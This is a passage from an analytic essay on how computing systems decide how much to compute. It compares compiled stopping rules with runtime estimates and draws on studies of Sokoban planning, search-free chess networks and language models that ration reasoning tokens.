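| 8 billion parameters, RaM | 63.5 | 139 | 89 |

RaM was at least as accurate as STaR with both models, within the margin of error, and used fewer tokens. The smaller model also became more selective, cutting its reasoning by 26% on hard questions and 44% on easy ones. The larger model cut its reasoning by 31% on both, so its balance between easy and hard questions was the same as with STaR.

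A model trained in this way has a compiled control rule. It cannot calculate the reward at run time, because the formula contains the correct answer. Training built the price of a token into the weights that determine when the model stops, as it did for the networks that vary their number of passes, and the model does not receive the price as an input. An owner whose computing costs doubled would have to train the model again or control its length by other means. (Whether larger reasoning models spend their tokens well is a separate question, which needs tests of its own.)

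A much smaller network learned to give itself more time to compute, although its reward had no term for thinking. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network with 1.29 million parameters that plays a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, where one wrong push can make a level impossible. The network loses 0.1 points for every step, gains 1 for each box on a target, and gains 10 for finishing. It does a fixed amount of computation per step and has no option to wait. But it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, usually near the start of a level, which gives it extra computation before its next push.

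Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that most of these circles give the network time to plan. They trained simple models to read the network's planned box movements from its internal activity. On hard levels, the plans scored 51% for accuracy when a circle began, compared with 68% at the same point in episodes where the network wasn't circling. The plans then improved 60% faster per step during circles than at other times. When they let the network compute for six steps before its first move, about 75% of the early circles disappeared.

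They then retrained the network with an option to stand still, at penalties from 0.05 to 0.1. The smaller the penalty, the more often the network stood still instead of walking in circles, while the total number of steps spent on the two stayed about the same. The share of levels solved varied between 60% and 70%. The penalties used in training therefore affected how the network waited, but the finished network receives only an image of the puzzle, so it follows whatever rule those penalties produced.

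*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later explained part of the planning mechanism. The network stores the direction in which it will push a box from each square. As it computes, it extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It can also remove the last few steps of a path that leads nowhere, so that another plan can take over. This helps explain why extra steps are useful. But the paper describes object-level planning, and a network could pace whenever its plan is incomplete without estimating the value of another step. The 2024 study looked for signs that the network assigns a value to each alternative plan and found none.

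### What only a runtime estimate can add

The Sokoban network's pacing depends on how good its current plan is, so a compiled rule can respond to information that arrives midway. The limit is the number of cases the rule has to cover. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that a full plan for a series of tests can grow exponentially, because it needs a branch for each result. With 30 yes-or-no tests, it can have more than a billion decision points. A program that plans as it goes only has to handle the results it gets. It will usually have to approximate, since finding even the best next test can be NP-hard, but a designer who compresses a billion cases into a short rule is also approximating.

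A designer can plan for a price that becomes known only at run time by installing a formula and letting the machine read the current price from a meter. If a second costs $c$, the sorter should run the slow reader whenever the quick reader's confidence is below $0.9 - 5c$. This threshold is 0.85 at the original price of 0.01 and 0.70 at a price of 0.04. The program still needs the price, as Russell and Subramanian show with their universal program. It runs through procedures designed for longer and longer deadlines. On a machine four times as fast, this program can match the best program for any particular deadline. When there is no deadline and each second has a cost, it has no basis for stopping unless someone supplies the cost or a target for quality.

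A formula like this works when the designer knows what the harm from delay will depend on. In the intensive care unit, it depends on the patient's condition. Even if each of the 37 quantities in the belief network had only two possible values, there would be 137 billion combinations. No designer could list them all, and a simple formula might fit many of them badly. An estimate made at the bedside has to fit only the current patient's combination.

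Unfamiliar inputs are the hardest case for a compiled rule, and RaM's results include a possible example. On a broad set of exam questions unlike those in training, the larger model used 28% fewer tokens than the STaR version but scored 36.4 on accuracy, compared with 40.2 for STaR. The margins of error overlap, and the smaller model did slightly better than its STaR counterpart, so the drop may be chance. A rule learned on one kind of question could also cause such a drop by cutting reasoning short on another.

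A runtime estimate does not necessarily do better on such inputs, because it also depends on stored figures. Suppose the sorting office starts to receive letters in a script that the slow reader gets right only 62% of the time. For a smudged letter with a confidence of 0.6, running the slow reader now adds 0.02, which is less than the 0.05 deducted for running it. The threshold rule still runs it, at a net loss of 0.03 per letter. An estimate that assumes the old accuracy of 90% leads to the same mistake and takes three seconds to compute. To avoid the mistake, the program needs evidence that the reader has become less reliable, such as a count of recent letters that were returned.

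If the machine can recognise unusual letters with little computation, it can keep the threshold for ordinary mail and use the estimate only for the rest. Furcy describes a similar arrangement, in which a more precise rule can override quick defaults. Spending three seconds on an estimate for one letter in a hundred lowers the average score by only 0.0003. The estimate is worthwhile if it improves the result on those letters by more than 0.03 each.

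## What does it take to find a good fixed program and keep it good?

A fixed procedure or a threshold takes little time to apply because its designers did the work beforehand. Whether that work pays depends on how often the program runs. Suppose that a fixed program costs $D$ more to design than a self-directing one, and that each use of it then saves $s$. The saving is the computing it avoids, minus the value of any quality it gives up. If the program runs $n$ times before its designers have to replace it, the extra design work pays when

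$$\frac{D}{n} < s$$

Suppose the extra design work costs $10,000 and each use saves one cent, so the work pays for itself after a million uses. A small firm that uses the program 20,000 times saves only $200 and loses $9,800 overall. An online service that uses it 50 million times a year gains $490,000 in the first year. Even if changing conditions forced the service to repeat the design work every month, it would still gain $380,000 a year. But if the fixed program's answers are worse by more than one cent per use, the net saving per use, $s$, is negative, and no number of uses will recover the design cost.

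### Two difficulties for the designer

Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, accepts bounded optimality as the right goal but doubts that designers can reach it. A program is best only for some expected set of inputs, and it is not obvious which set to expect. Das imagines a learner called Mary who has to predict 100 yes-or-no outcomes and finds out after each prediction whether she was right. Even with exact limits on her computing, no single learning method is clearly the best across different kinds of data, so her designer has to guess what kind she will get. A machine that does many jobs is even harder to design. Time and memory used for one job are unavailable for the others, so the best program overall may not be the best for any one of them.

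Das also raises the difficulty, familiar from Conitzer and Sandholm's results, that finding the best program is usually intractable even when the designer knows what inputs to expect. He recommends relying on good engineering instead of proof. Designers should test programs on the most realistic problems possible and use the best program anyone has found so far. Das suggests that an economist modeling an investor use the program they would trust with their own money. This advice is sensible, but it leaves open how long to keep looking. The break-even formula gives a rough answer. If another week of tuning costs $2,000 and would probably save a further thousandth of a cent per use, it isn't worthwhile even for the service with 50 million uses, because it would save only $500 in a year.

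Software now does some of this searching. Hüllermeier and colleagues describe automated machine learning as computationally demanding deliberation about which program to build, because a tool has to train each candidate before it can judge it. Some tools reduce the computation by starting with methods that did well on earlier datasets, so design work on one problem can make the next one faster to solve. Others reserve most of the data for promising candidates.

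Self-directing programs also need design work. Svegliato and Zilberstein write in *Adaptive Metareasoning for Bounded Rational Agents* that existing methods for controlling anytime algorithms "rely on extensive offline work" and on assumptions that limit their use in practice. For instance, Hansen and Zilberstein's policy for checking on a computation requires statistics on how fast answers improve. Svegliato and Zilberstein propose that the program learn its control policy by reinforcement learning instead. This reduces the preparation, but the program may choose badly while it learns. $D$ is only the difference in design cost between the two programs, so it can be small, or negative if the self-directing program takes more preparation.

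### Does a fixed program have to list every case?

An older objection is that fixed programs can be too large. In 1987 Marcel Schoppers proposed *universal plans*, which specify in advance what a robot should do in every situation it might meet. Matthew Ginsberg replied in 1989 that such plans grow exponentially with the number of things the robot can sense. A complete table of responses for 30 yes-or-no sensors has about a billion rows, like the full plan for 30 tests described earlier.

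Compression cannot solve this in general. A robot with 30 sensors and two possible actions has two to the power of a billion possible tables. Programs even a hundred bits shorter than the full table can reproduce only a tiny fraction of these tables, because there are far fewer such programs than tables.

Schoppers answered that a universal plan does not have to be a table. His own were decision trees, which test only the conditions that matter. David Chapman described a program, Blockhead, that solved a block-stacking puzzle of the kind Ginsberg considered out of reach. It used a fairly small fixed network and a simulated visual system that picked out the relevant blocks. Ginsberg's counting argument applies to arbitrary tables, but the responses people want from machines usually follow patterns. For example, the mail sorter's threshold of 0.85 covers every possible confidence level in one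 line.

Researchers can measure how much such patterns reduce the work. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens, each trying to connect opposite sides of the board. Adding one row and one column multiplied the computing needed to learn perfect play by about seven. Going from an 8×8 to a 9×9 board adds 17 cells, each of which can be empty or hold either player's token, so a complete table could have up to 129 million times as many rows. The networks therefore avoided nearly all of the growth that Ginsberg feared, although a small search on each move helped them. But sevenfold growth is still exponential, and if the trend continued, a 13×13 board would take about 2,400 times as much training as a 9×9 one.

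### Learning a program from a sample of inputs

Russell and Subramanian's theorems about deadlines assume that the designer already knows how good each procedure is. Another of their theorems drops this assumption, which partly addresses Das's worry about which inputs to expect.

The designer collects a sample of letters and uses a learning algorithm to produce one procedure for each possible run time. With probability at least $1-\delta$, each learned procedure has a quality within $\varepsilon$ of the best procedure in the program class with the same run time. The designer also estimates the quality of each learned procedure, and with probability at least $1-\delta_q$ the estimate is correct to within $\varepsilon_q$. The designer then chooses and orders the procedures as if the estimates were exact. If $l$ is the resulting program, Russell and Subramanian prove that

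$$V(l_{\mathrm{opt}}, M, \mathbf{E}) - V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) \;\le\; \varepsilon + 2\varepsilon_q$$

as long as none of the learning or estimation fails.

The $\varepsilon$ is the loss from using learned procedures instead of the best ones. It does not grow with the sequence's length, because a sequence's value is a weighted average of the qualities of its procedures. The $2\varepsilon_q$ is the loss from choosing the wrong program. If estimates can be off by 0.01, a program worth 0.85 and one worth 0.87 can both appear worth 0.86, so the designer may pick the worse one.

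The designer needs about 26,500 letters to estimate one reader's accuracy to within 0.01 with a 1% chance of failure, according to a standard statistical bound. Russell and Subramanian multiply the chance of failure by the number of procedures in the best program. For the quality estimates, it is safer to multiply by the number of candidates, because a lucky result for any of them can mislead the designer. With 40 candidates, keeping the total chance of a bad estimate below 1% takes about 45,000 letters. The designer can test all 40 on the same letters, which would take just over five days to arrive at one every ten seconds.

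The theorem bounds the number of examples the designer needs but not the computation needed to find the best procedure for them, so Das's point about intractability still applies. It also requires future letters to come from the same mix as the sample. Russell and Subramanian consider this requirement too restrictive, partly because an agent that learns may change the situations it later meets. They add that an agent whose program is too small may have to keep rewriting itself as the program becomes obsolete. Each rewrite adds another $D$ to the break-even formula and spreads each $D$ over fewer uses.

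### One program for every kind of time pressure

Designers can avoid some rewriting with Russell and Subramanian's universal program, which takes the best programs for known deadlines of one, two, four, eight seconds and so on, and runs them in turn.

The universal program needs a machine four times as fast because it doubles its time allowance with each run. To match a rival that acts at time $t$, it has to complete a run with an allowance of at least $t$. The first such run has an allowance of less than $2t$, and all the earlier runs together take less time than that run. The total is therefore less than $4t$, so a machine four times as fast completes the run by time $t$.

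Russell and Subramanian build this allowance into a weaker standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. Roughly, a program meets this standard if, on a machine that is faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine.

The earlier example of rules $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, which take two, five and seven seconds, shows what universality costs. For deadlines of one, two, four and eight seconds, the best choices are nothing, $r_1$, $r_1$ again and $r_3$. With the deadline again equally likely to fall at any moment from 0 to 10 seconds, the values are:

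| Program | Original machine | Machine four times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Universal program | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Best program for this deadline | 0.25 | 0.58 |

On the faster machine, the universal program easily beats the best program on the original machine, as the theorem guarantees. But the extra speed accounts for all of the gain, since a program designed for this deadline does better than the universal program on either machine. The same limitation applies to Russell and Subramanian's simulated mail sorter, where the universal program sorted faster and more accurately than programs designed for each arrival rate but ran on a machine four times as fast.

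When each second has a price and there is no deadline signal, the universal program stops once it reaches a target quality, which is the quality that the best program for that price would reach. Working out this target requires some of the design work that universality was meant to avoid. For an owner who pays for computing, a universal program is therefore most useful when deadlines are unpredictable and redesign is expensive.

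### Chess without search

Chess is a harder test of how much run-time computation designers can replace. Strong chess programs have traditionally searched possible continuations before each move. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to build the results of such a search into a neural network that plays without searching.

Stockfish 16, the strongest search program at the time, scored every legal move in about 530 million positions from 10 million Lichess games. At 50 milliseconds per move, the 15.3 billion scores took about 8,864 days of computing, spread over many machines. A network with 270 million parameters was then trained to predict the scores. During a game, the network scores each legal move once, and the program plays the move with the highest score. The amount of computing depends on the number of legal moves, but the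 program never does extra computing because a position is difficult.

Memorisation cannot explain the result, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. In fast games on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. When its five best moves all seemed almost certain to win, it sometimes switched between plans without finishing the game, so Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish's search to choose among them.

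They also held a tournament that included two programs trained by playing against themselves, DeepMind's AlphaZero and the open-source Leela Chess Zero, each with and without search. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76%.

| System | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2299 | not tested |
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
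| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | not applicable | 2935 |

Without search, AlphaZero and Leela evaluated the position after each legal move once. With search, they ran 400 simulations per move, roughly 13 to 20 times as many evaluations. Search raised AlphaZero's rating by 478 Elo points and Leela's by 440. A 440-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 93%.

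These gains come from doing more computation and from using early results to choose which continuations to examine next. The tournament cannot show how much each contributed. None of the gains come from deciding how long to think, because the searching versions had a fixed number of simulations.

Stockfish needs about 1.5 seconds to score every move in a position. By the break-even formula, even if the network took no time at all, it would have to choose about 510 million moves, or 13 million games' worth, to save as much computing as Stockfish used to produce the training data. That figure excludes the computing used to train the network, which was more than 600 points weaker than Stockfish at 1.5 seconds per position. Ruoss and colleagues were testing whether a network could approximate a search, and they say theirs is too slow to be a practical chess program.

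Better network design soon greatly reduced the computation needed to play chess without search. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, changed how the network represents relations between squares. The new design can learn connections between distant squares, such as the opposite ends of a diagonal, which a bishop can cross in one move. Their largest network chose a move from a single evaluation of the position and earned a rating of 2347. It used 12.8 billion operations per move, compared with 427 billion for Ruoss and colleagues' network. Evaluating every legal move took 20 times as much computation and added only 38 points.

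Designing the program still required a lot of search. The training data came from 500 million games played by an older network that searched 600 positions per move. At about 200 moves a game, that network searched up to 60 trillion positions in total.

A compiled evaluation can occasionally be more accurate than a long search. In one game that Monroe and Chalmers describe, Leela was losing but built a *fortress*, a defensive set-up that the opponent cannot break. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated the position as winning for itself. Monroe and Chalmers' network put the probability of a draw at 76% in a single evaluation, and the game was drawn. They picked this position as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

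### Where search still wins

For a given network, search still adds a great deal. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a network with 6.3 million parameters in two and a half days on a single computer with eight graphics processors. Renting the computer for this final run cost $43.20. Braun then measured the network's strength with different amounts of search, on a scale that is not comparable with the ratings above:

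| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The first hundred searches add nearly six times as many points as the last 90,000. An owner who pays for computing might therefore stop at a few hundred searches, but would give up searching altogether only if each search were very expensive.

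Replacing the network with a smaller one saved less computation than its size suggests. Braun trained a "student" network with about a thirteenth of the parameters. With 100,000 searches per move, it reached 2,873 points, slightly below the original network with 1,000 searches. In a separate comparison, another student of about the same relative size could run only 2.9 times as many searches as its teacher in the same time, and was still 166 points weaker.

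The strongest chess programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both with search. Search also helps language models that play chess. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a model on board games and used it to guide a tree search. The combined system reached grandmaster level while considering roughly 100 to 1,000 moves per decision, a number they describe as comparable to a human player's.

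Schultz and colleagues also trained a model to write out a search as text before choosing its move, and its strength rose smoothly as they allowed it more search. Ruoss and colleagues had compiled the results of a search into their model. The model from Schultz and colleagues instead learned how to search, so it still has to do most of its computing at run time.

### Exchanging training for search

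Designers can also train a network more so that it needs less search. Jones measured this trade-off on a 9×9 Hex board, using networks saved at different stages of training and searches of 1 to 512 positions per move. With ten times as much training, a network could reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the search, down to the minimum of one position per move.

The two factors are similar, but they apply to very different amounts of computing. A search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve play in all of them. Whether the exchange pays therefore depends on $n$, as before. Suppose training takes $T$ units of computing, and the program then uses $k$ units of search on each of $n$ moves. Ten times the training adds $9T$ and saves $\tfrac{14}{15}nk$, so it pays when

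$$nk > 9.6\,T$$

The extra training is worthwhile if the program would otherwise spend about ten times as much on search over its lifetime as its designers spent on training it.

If Jones's rate also holds for smaller changes, the total $T + nk$ is lowest when training makes up 54% of it. A program that will make ten times as many moves should then get 2.9 times as much training and use 3.5 times less search per move. So for a widely used program, reducing this total favours more compilation and less run-time search, at least where this rate applies.

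Hex on a small board may be an unusually favourable case, because the networks could learn to play it perfectly. Braun's chess network reached a plateau, and Braun expects further training with the same method to add tens of points rather than hundreds. Search added 1,593 points to that network. Designers who reach such a plateau can gain little strength from more training, so they have to improve the method, use a different network or let the program search.

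### When the inputs change

A compiled program can also lose its value after release, as Das's concern about expected inputs suggests. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested this with their own search-free network in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. It had 270 million parameters, like Ruoss and colleagues' largest, but they trained it only to copy Stockfish's chosen moves, and it played much worse.

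They entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960, which has the same rules but shuffles the pieces at the start. Its rating was 115 points above that of one of the middle versions of Stockfish in standard chess, but 124 points below it in Chess960. In Horde, where one side has 36 pawns and no king, the network came last against a related set of programs.

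Although the network lost much of its skill, 99.4% of its moves in Chess960 and 96% in Horde were still legal. Stockfish searches from whatever position is on the board, so an unfamiliar start affects it less. Against opponents on Lichess, however, the network's rating was about the same in Chess960 as in standard chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings. If so, a compiled program may keep its standing in a changed environment when its competitors are compiled too.

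Replacing an outdated program carries risks. Braun's system regularly copied newly trained weights into a faster version of the network for play. A software fault once changed the network's predictions during copying, even though the system reported success. Braun traced the fault by comparing the two versions on 516 positions. Another time, the system switched to a larger network because it had a lower error on the training data, although it was about 270 points weaker in play. Braun now compares each new copy's predictions with the original's, and requires a larger network to be competitive with the current one in two consecutive matches before replacing it. Checks like these add to $D$ every time designers update a program, and the $43.20 for Braun's final run does not include development or evaluation.

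## Do language models spend their reasoning better than a fixed budget would?

A chess network without search does about the same amount of computation on every move, but language models that reason in text already vary theirs, because they write until they reach an answer. Someone who pays by the token needs to know whether this variation produces more correct answers than a fixed rule would with the same number of tokens.

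To find out, researchers have to give the same model the same questions and the same total budget, then compare letting the model divide the budget with giving each question a fixed amount. They also have to count any tokens the model uses to decide. Few studies do all of this. Many compare a trained system with an untrained one, or a system that saves tokens with one that has no limit. The fixed budget is also usually just a ceiling. A model allowed 2,000 tokens for a question may finish after 400, so it still follows a compiled rule for stopping early.

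### One budget for a whole exam

In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models maths exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, with 50 exams of each length. Five of the models have between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the other two are preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Pro. The prompt showed every question with its point value and stated one token budget for the whole exam, which did not grow with the number of questions. A model could work in any order, skip questions or return to them. Once it finished or ran out of tokens, the researchers asked for its answers in a separate step that did not count against the budget.

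A sensible examinee would look for questions that offer many points for little work. The models mostly started at the top and worked down. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation between the order in which they worked on questions and the order on the page averaged 0.68. The number of tokens they spent on a question was related to its position, difficulty and value as follows:

| Tokens spent, correlated with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
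|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Point value | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |

The models used fewer tokens on later questions, and the drop was larger in longer exams. A question's point value made almost no difference. Harder questions got more tokens, but this effect faded as the budget tightened, when planning for difficulty would have been most useful. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models react to difficulty once they start a question and don't set tokens aside for it beforehand.

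The models therefore reached few of the questions in long exams. The five smaller models did substantial work on 4.0 questions out of 5 on average, but only 8.1 out of 20. DeepSeek-V4 Flash worked on 4.5 questions when there were 10 and 4.7 when there were 20.

Working on only a few questions would be reasonable if they were the ones that earned the most points per token. To check, the researchers gave each model every question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens, and ranked the questions by points earned per token used. In one set of ten-question exams, the questions a model had chosen to work on overlapped with the top-ranked ones by 59%, the same as random choice would give, and with the earliest ones by 76%. On average, models spent 32% of their tokens on questions they had failed even with the large separate budget.

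When easy questions carried the most points, putting the hard questions first cut the two DeepSeek models' scores by 16 to 19 percentage points on average, because they kept working from the top. Telling models to plan how to use their reasoning budget raised the share of questions the smaller models worked on in the longest exams from 40% to 54%, but they did not favour the questions worth more points any more than before.

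Fan and colleagues also compared this behaviour with a simple fixed rule that gives each question its own prompt and an equal share of the budget. In this comparison, the questions came in random order, and harder ones were worth more points.

| Questions in the exam | Models that did better dividing the budget themselves | Average difference from an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 of 7 | +2.6 points |
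| 10 | 3 of 7 | −0.4 points |
| 20 | 0 of 7 | −5.0 points |

An equal split can't move tokens from a question that needs 300 to one that needs 3,000, and any tokens left over from an easy question are lost. It still beat all seven models on the longest exams. On the shortest exams, spending heavily on the first few questions sometimes helped, since the model could finish those questions.

The paper warns against attributing the whole difference to poor rationing. The equal split gives each question its own prompt, which also removes interference between questions, since a model working on its seventeenth question doesn't have the previous sixteen in its context. This may account for some of the five points, but the experiment cannot show how many. The distinction matters less to a customer with twenty questions, who can get both benefits by sending them separately.

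The models behaved much the same way on a test of predicting what a short Python function returns. The budget of 3,000 tokens was enough for about three typical questions, and the models attempted the questions almost exactly in the order given.

### Planning before solving

To separate rationing from interference, a test must have the model divide the budget but solve each problem alone. *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) came close to this with 20 models, including GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM 5.1, and ran ten of them both with and without extended reasoning. Each model first attempted every problem in a separate session, and the researchers recorded whether it succeeded and how many tokens it used. The model then saw about 30 problems at once, without these records, and a budget equal to half the tokens it had used on them. It had to write a plan for which problems to attempt,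 in what order, and with how many tokens each.

The researchers scored the plans against the recorded attempts. A score of 0 matches taking the problems in random order until the budget runs out, and a score of 1 matches the best choice that someone with the records could make. The lenient scoring treated the plan's token limits as advice and counted the tokens each problem had used in its recorded attempt. Under this scoring, plans averaged 0.10 across maths, science, coding and general expert knowledge, so the models' choice and ordering of problems achieved about a tenth of the possible gain. That figure doesn't account for the tokens the model used to write the plan, which the budget excluded.

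Under the strict scoring, a problem counted only if the plan gave it at least as many tokens as the recorded attempt had used, and the plan paid for the full allowance either way. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta took 1,143 plans and changed only the allowances, keeping the same problems, order and total budget:

| Tokens allowed for each chosen problem | Score |
|---|---|
| The model's own figures | −0.57 |
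| An equal share of the budget | −0.13 |
| The recorded number plus 20% | +0.12 |
| No separate limits (lenient scoring) | +0.21 |

Splitting the budget equally worked much better than using the models' own token allocations. Interference between questions cannot explain the difference, because each recorded attempt came from a separate session. The models gave too few tokens to 80% of the problems they chose, typically about a quarter of what the recorded attempt had used. The equal split may also have benefited from assigning the whole budget, if the models' low allocations left part of it unassigned.

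Both sets of limits scored below zero, which is worse than taking problems in random order and letting each attempt run to its end. Under this scoring, a limit that is slightly too low wastes all the computation used on that problem. A designer who cannot predict well how much computation each problem needs may do better to limit only the total and let the model's trained stopping rule end each attempt.

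The strict scoring assumes that a model would write the same solution whatever its allowance. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta tested this by telling three models their own allowances and asking them to solve the problems again. The models stayed within the allowance on only 6% to 37% of problems, so their plans poorly predicted how much computation they would use. But accuracy rose, from 8.8% to 17.1% for GLM 5.1, so the recorded attempts are also an imperfect guide to how models perform when told their allowances. The size of the loss in live use is therefore uncertain.

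The strict score was still negative in 66 of 71 sets made up entirely of problems that the model had already solved, so difficulty in judging which problems are solvable does not explain the low allowances. Extended reasoning did help models skip science questions that had no answer. They left 47% of those questions out of their plans with it and 26% without it.

### Learning how many answers to sample

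Neither study trained its models to ration their reasoning, and a model may need training to do that well. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a small separate program trained to set the budget. For each question, the program chooses whether to sample 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 answers from a language model, and the most common one becomes the final answer.

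They began by collecting 48 answers to each of 200 competition maths questions, which allowed them to estimate the accuracy $\mathrm{Acc}(x,b)$ on question $x$ with $b$ samples. With a price $\lambda$ per sample, the best number for that question is

$$b^*(x) = \operatorname*{argmax}_b\,\big[\mathrm{Acc}(x,b) - \lambda b\big]$$

A higher penalty per sample lowers the average number of samples, so the researchers could search for the penalty that matched a given average budget. They then trained a classifier to predict $b^*(x)$ from features such as the question's length and whether it contains fractions. This is a compiled control rule, because the penalty is applied entirely beforehand.

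Even with an average budget of three samples per question, 63% to 69% of questions should get only one, because the model either answers them correctly at once or hardly ever does. The extra samples should go to the minority of questions on which the model is right often enough for voting to help. If the compute for one sample is weighted as equal to about 10 percentage points of accuracy, every question should get one sample, so there is no choice to make. This fits the earlier result that choosing how much to compute helps only when that weight is in a middle range.

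With an average budget of two samples, the results on the maths questions were:

| Model | Two samples for every question | Learned rule | Samples used by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.7% | 56.2% | 1.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.4% | 51.2% | 1.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.1% | 54.1% | 1.89 |

Two is a particularly bad fixed number of samples to compare against, so this improvement with slightly less compute is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model is right with probability $p$ and a coin toss settles disagreements, two votes are right with probability $p^2 + p(1-p) = p$, the same as one.

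The largest reported gains, 5.2 to 6.4 points, come from a budget of three samples per question, where the learned rule used more samples than the fixed rule. Three was not one of the options, so the fixed rule used two samples while the learned rule averaged 2.6 to 2.9. A fairer comparison is with a random mix of budgets that averaged 2.98 samples. For DeepSeek-V3, the mix scored 53.4%, and the learned rule scored 57.5% with 2.73 samples. If the mix gave half the questions two samples and the other half four, giving every question four samples would score about 55%, still below the learned rule.

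It is less clear how much of this gain would carry over to new questions. In the main results, the classifier picked the best number of samples for at least 91% of questions. In a separate test over ten random splits of the data, it was right 82% of the time, compared with about 75% for always picking one sample. The main accuracy figures also vary by only about 0.1 points between splits. That would be surprising if each came from 40 unseen questions, so they probably include questions from training. Zhai and colleagues also list the model's accuracy on a single attempt among the most useful features, but nobody can measure that for a new question without already having the answer.

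### Estimating the cost of each problem

Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, trained the language model itself, using the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They gave it tests of three maths problems, one easy, one moderate and one very hard. The model had 1,024 tokens for the whole test and had to answer the problems in order. Before each problem, it wrote a label that either predicted the length of the solution (fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512) or said it should skip the problem.

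In the first stage of training, the model learned from examples with suitable labels, including skips for problems it had repeatedly failed. In the second, it practised on whole test papers and earned a point for each correct answer whose length fell within the predicted range. The label is a coarse runtime estimate of how much computation a problem needs, and the model weighs that estimate against its chance of success only when deciding whether to skip.

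Zhao and colleagues also trained a version without labels, which earned points for correct answers alone. That version has a compiled control rule, like the models trained with the RaM reward. They tested both on papers in mixed order and with harder problems earlier, and also with half the usual budget. The scores are out of 3:

| Program | 1,024 tokens, mixed order | 1,024 tokens, harder first | 512 tokens, mixed order | 512 tokens, harder first |
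|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Untrained model, estimating costs first | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Trained without labels | 1.21 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Trained with labels | 1.13 | 1.12 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

None of these programs splits the tokens equally, so the table does not show whether self-direction beats a fixed budget. It does roughly compare a compiled rule with a runtime estimate. The compiled rule was slightly better at the training budget, and the estimate was clearly better when the budget was halved. This is consistent with runtime estimates being most useful when conditions differ from those the designer prepared for. The evidence comes from only one small model, and the two versions differed in their rewards as well as their labels.

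The second row shows that asking for estimates is not enough. The untrained model predicted how much computation it would need in a separate step, which used part of the same budget. It scored lower in three of the four settings than when it simply started solving.

Most of the gain from training probably has little to do with rationing. Zhao and colleagues also tested the models with 4,096 tokens for three problems, a limit that hardly matters, since the trained model did no better with it than with 1,024. In mixed order, the trained model scored 38% of the available points and the untrained one 23%. This gap of 15 percentage points is nearly as large as the 18-point gap at 1,024 tokens, so the trained model must be better at producing correct answers. Rationing seems to matter more when tokens are very scarce, since the gap was 26 points with 512 tokens and the harder problems first.

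The actual length fell within the predicted range for 87% to 92% of problems. The model may have accurately estimated how much work each problem would take, but it could also have written each solution to fit the range it had just predicted.

### A controller that reads the reasoning

A question's text gives limited information about how much reasoning it needs. In *MetaCtrl*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter controller to monitor another model's reasoning as it is generated. At the end of a paragraph, the controller can let the reasoning continue or instruct the model to be more concise, skip unnecessary steps, or finish. The controller's training reward was −1 for a wrong answer and +1 for a right one, with a bonus of up to 0.5 for correct solutions that were short compared with other correct attempts at the same problem.

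At run time, the controller maps the reasoning so far to one of the four actions without calculating the value of another paragraph. This makes it a compiled control rule, although applying it takes much more computation than comparing a confidence level with a threshold. The table gives averages over four maths and science benchmarks. The controller was trained only with the first model.

| Model doing the reasoning | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the controller | Change in the model's tokens |
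|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.3% | 59.0% | −47% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 62.3% | 62.1% | −46% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 70.5% | −50% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.0% | 74.1% | −54% |

The savings are large, and they carried over to models the controller was not trained on. But the comparison is with models that stop on their own, so it shows that their stopping rule wastes tokens. A well-chosen fixed limit might have saved those tokens too. The table's token counts also leave out the controller's computation. Wen and colleagues report that the whole system was still considerably faster than the model alone with the same amount of GPU memory, so this overhead does not cancel the saving.

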